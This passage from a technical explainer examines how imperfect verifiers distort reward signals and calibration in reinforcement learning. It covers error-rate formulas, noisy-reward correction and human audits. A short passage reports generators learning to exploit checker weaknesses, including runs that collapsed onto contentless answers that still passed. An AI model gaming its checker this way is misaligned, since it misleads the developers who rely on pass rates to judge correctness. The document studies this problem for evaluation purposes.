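| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Model's own check | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

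The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were similar, with 20% to 78% of passes wrong. The 100% for the public tests and constraint checks follows from treating every violation as an error. That assumption fails if a test is faulty, and Zhang's audit showed that some of the extra MBPP+ tests were.

The public tests catch nearly the same share of wrong programs on CodeContests as on TACO, but the share of passing programs that are wrong is three times as high on TACO, mostly because fewer attempts there are correct. With a = 0.087 and b = 0 in the formula, the CodeContests figures imply that 25% of attempts are correct, which matches the 25.0% single-attempt accuracy that Xu and colleagues report separately. With a = 0.121, the TACO figures imply that only about 6% are correct. TACO is therefore close to the worked example at the start of this section, but with a higher false acceptance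 rate.

The model's own check is a poor basis for estimating the probability that a solution is correct. Its figures imply that about half of the solutions are correct and that it accepts 87.5% of the wrong ones and 99.5% of the correct ones. A calibrated score for passing would therefore lie between about 0.875 and 0.995. Converting that score into a probability of being correct stretches this range to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.01 in the score becomes an error of about 0.08 in the probability.

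When a checker never rejects a correct solution, a solution is at most as likely to be correct as it is to pass. A system can therefore abandon an attempt if a calibrated score puts its chance of passing at 0.03. A score of 0.9 gives no comparable assurance that the answer is right, because wrong solutions can also pass, and on TACO about two-thirds of the solutions that pass are wrong.

Xu and colleagues also warn that false acceptance rises during training as the generator learns to satisfy the partial checks. They therefore avoid estimating error rates and train only on the failures. This approach doesn't work for a value model, because failure labels alone give it no success rate to predict.

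### Estimating and correcting the noise

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the inversion to correct rewards. It replaces each verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with (verdict − a)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a failure becomes −0.14. Both values lie outside the range of a probability, but on average the corrected reward equals the true correctness if the rates are right and constant.

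A second version of the method needs only the false rejection rate, b, which the system estimates during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 600 of 1,000 answers and rejects 400. The language model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and finds six of them correct, which scales up to an estimated 60 false rejections among the 400. If all 600 accepted answers are correct, there are 660 correct answers in total, and b is 60/660, or about 9%.

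Sampling error alone gives this estimate a range of about 6% to 12% (one standard error either way). The second checker's errors could matter more. Suppose six of the 40 answers are correct, and the second checker has the same error rates as the language model in the first table. It would overturn the verdicts on about five of the six correct answers and 11 of the 34 wrong ones, and the estimate of b would rise to about 21%.

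When four small models were trained with the second version, their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with uncorrected rule-based rewards. Cai and colleagues also tested both versions when the constant-rate assumption fails. They set the false acceptance rate to 0.2 throughout and the false rejection rate to 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Average accuracy was 17.6% without correction and 31% to 32% with either version.

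An inaccurate correction for checker errors can harm probability estimates much more than it harms training. In that test, a solution with a 0.5 probability of being correct would pass with probability 0.575 in one format and 0.375 in the other. If the formats are equally common, the average false rejection rate is 0.25. Using that average to convert the pass probabilities back into probabilities of correctness gives 0.68 and 0.32. Both estimates are off by 0.18, but training with average rates can still push the generator towards correct answers.

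Gupta and Joshi cite a harder case, in which the wrong reference answers came from the model's own typical mistakes. The second version failed in that case even with the true error rates. Such mistakes depend on the question, so two overall rates don't describe them.

### Calibration tests that use the same checker

Suppose 1,000 solutions each have a score of 0.8, and 800 pass the checker. The reliability table would show perfect calibration whether all 800 were correct or 200 of them were wrong, because the data don't show which solutions are correct. Testing on new problems or refitting the scores with the same checker wouldn't change this.

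*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this point for reinforcement learning. If a checker accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones, a complete record of the problems, answers, verdicts and model parameters has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. No method that uses only this record can therefore tell the two cases apart, or be guaranteed to identify which accepted answers are wrong. The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be wrong. In practice, someone may know enough mathematics to spot a mistake, but that knowledge is evidence from outside the record.

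The same ambiguity hides changes during training. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of the passes rises from 10% to 30%, the share of correct solutions falls from 45% to 42%. The predictions of a value model that keeps up with training would rise with the pass rate, even though fewer solutions are correct. In the extreme case, a generator learns to exploit a weakness in its checker. Gupta and Joshi describe model-based checkers that accept answers with no real content, and training runs that collapsed onto such answers. A value model could be almost perfectly calibrated to the checker's verdicts on those runs. False acceptances also cancel much of the benefit of choosing which problems to sample, as the replays of stored solutions showed.

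These limits affect how to read the calibration errors reported for process reward models. After refitting, Park and colleagues still found an ECE of 0.086 for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, where about 80% of solutions passed the checker. If the checker rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, about 89% of solutions would actually be correct. That 9-point difference is as large as the remaining error, so false rejections could account for some of the apparent overestimation. They couldn't explain the much larger errors for weak generators, since correcting for the same rejection rate would raise Llama-3.2-1B's pass rate only from 23% to about 26%.

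### Audits with independent labels

A test of correctness needs labels from another source. One option is for people to grade a sample of solutions, chosen separately from the passes and failures at each level of score. For each level,

share correct = pass rate × correct share of passes + (1 − pass rate) × correct share of failures.

This formula doesn't assume constant error rates, because the audit measures both shares at every level. Suppose a scorer has rated 8,000 attempts near 0.1 and 2,000 near 0.9, and is perfectly calibrated against its checker. People grade 50 passes and 50 failures at each level:

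| Mean score | Pass rate | Audited passes that are correct | Audited failures that are correct | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 49 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 92% |

The low scores are twice the share of correct solutions, and the high scores are slightly below it. A random sample of 200 attempts would have contained only about 16 passes with low scores, too few to measure their error rate well.

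The failures need attention as well. Finding no correct solution among 50 low-scoring failures still allows, at 95% confidence, for up to 5.8% of all low-scoring failures to be correct. Because failures make up 90% of the low-scoring group, the share of correct solutions in the group could be as high as 10%, and the score of 0.1 could be right. Auditing more low-scoring failures would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. If a failed test reliably proves that a program is wrong, the auditors can skip the failures and grade only passes.

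The sample should cover many problems. Zhang's 2,821 cases clustered by task, so the 95% interval for the confirmed share runs from 36% to 61%. The same number of independent cases would have given a margin of about 2 points. Graders should not see the score or the verdict, and auditors should write down the rules for unclear cases, since changes to such rules moved Zhang's result by 21 points.

A second automatic checker requires less work and can cover every solution, but it helps only if its errors differ from those of the original. Two answer matchers that use the same wrong reference answer, such as the one for Tina's sodas, will make the same mistakes. Language models on a panel share errors too, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

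People can grade most of the solutions on which the two checkers disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. Weighting each group by its share of all solutions then gives an estimate of the overall error rate. Error rates depend on the model that writes the solutions, so a developer needs to repeat the audit on the new model's solutions after each major update.
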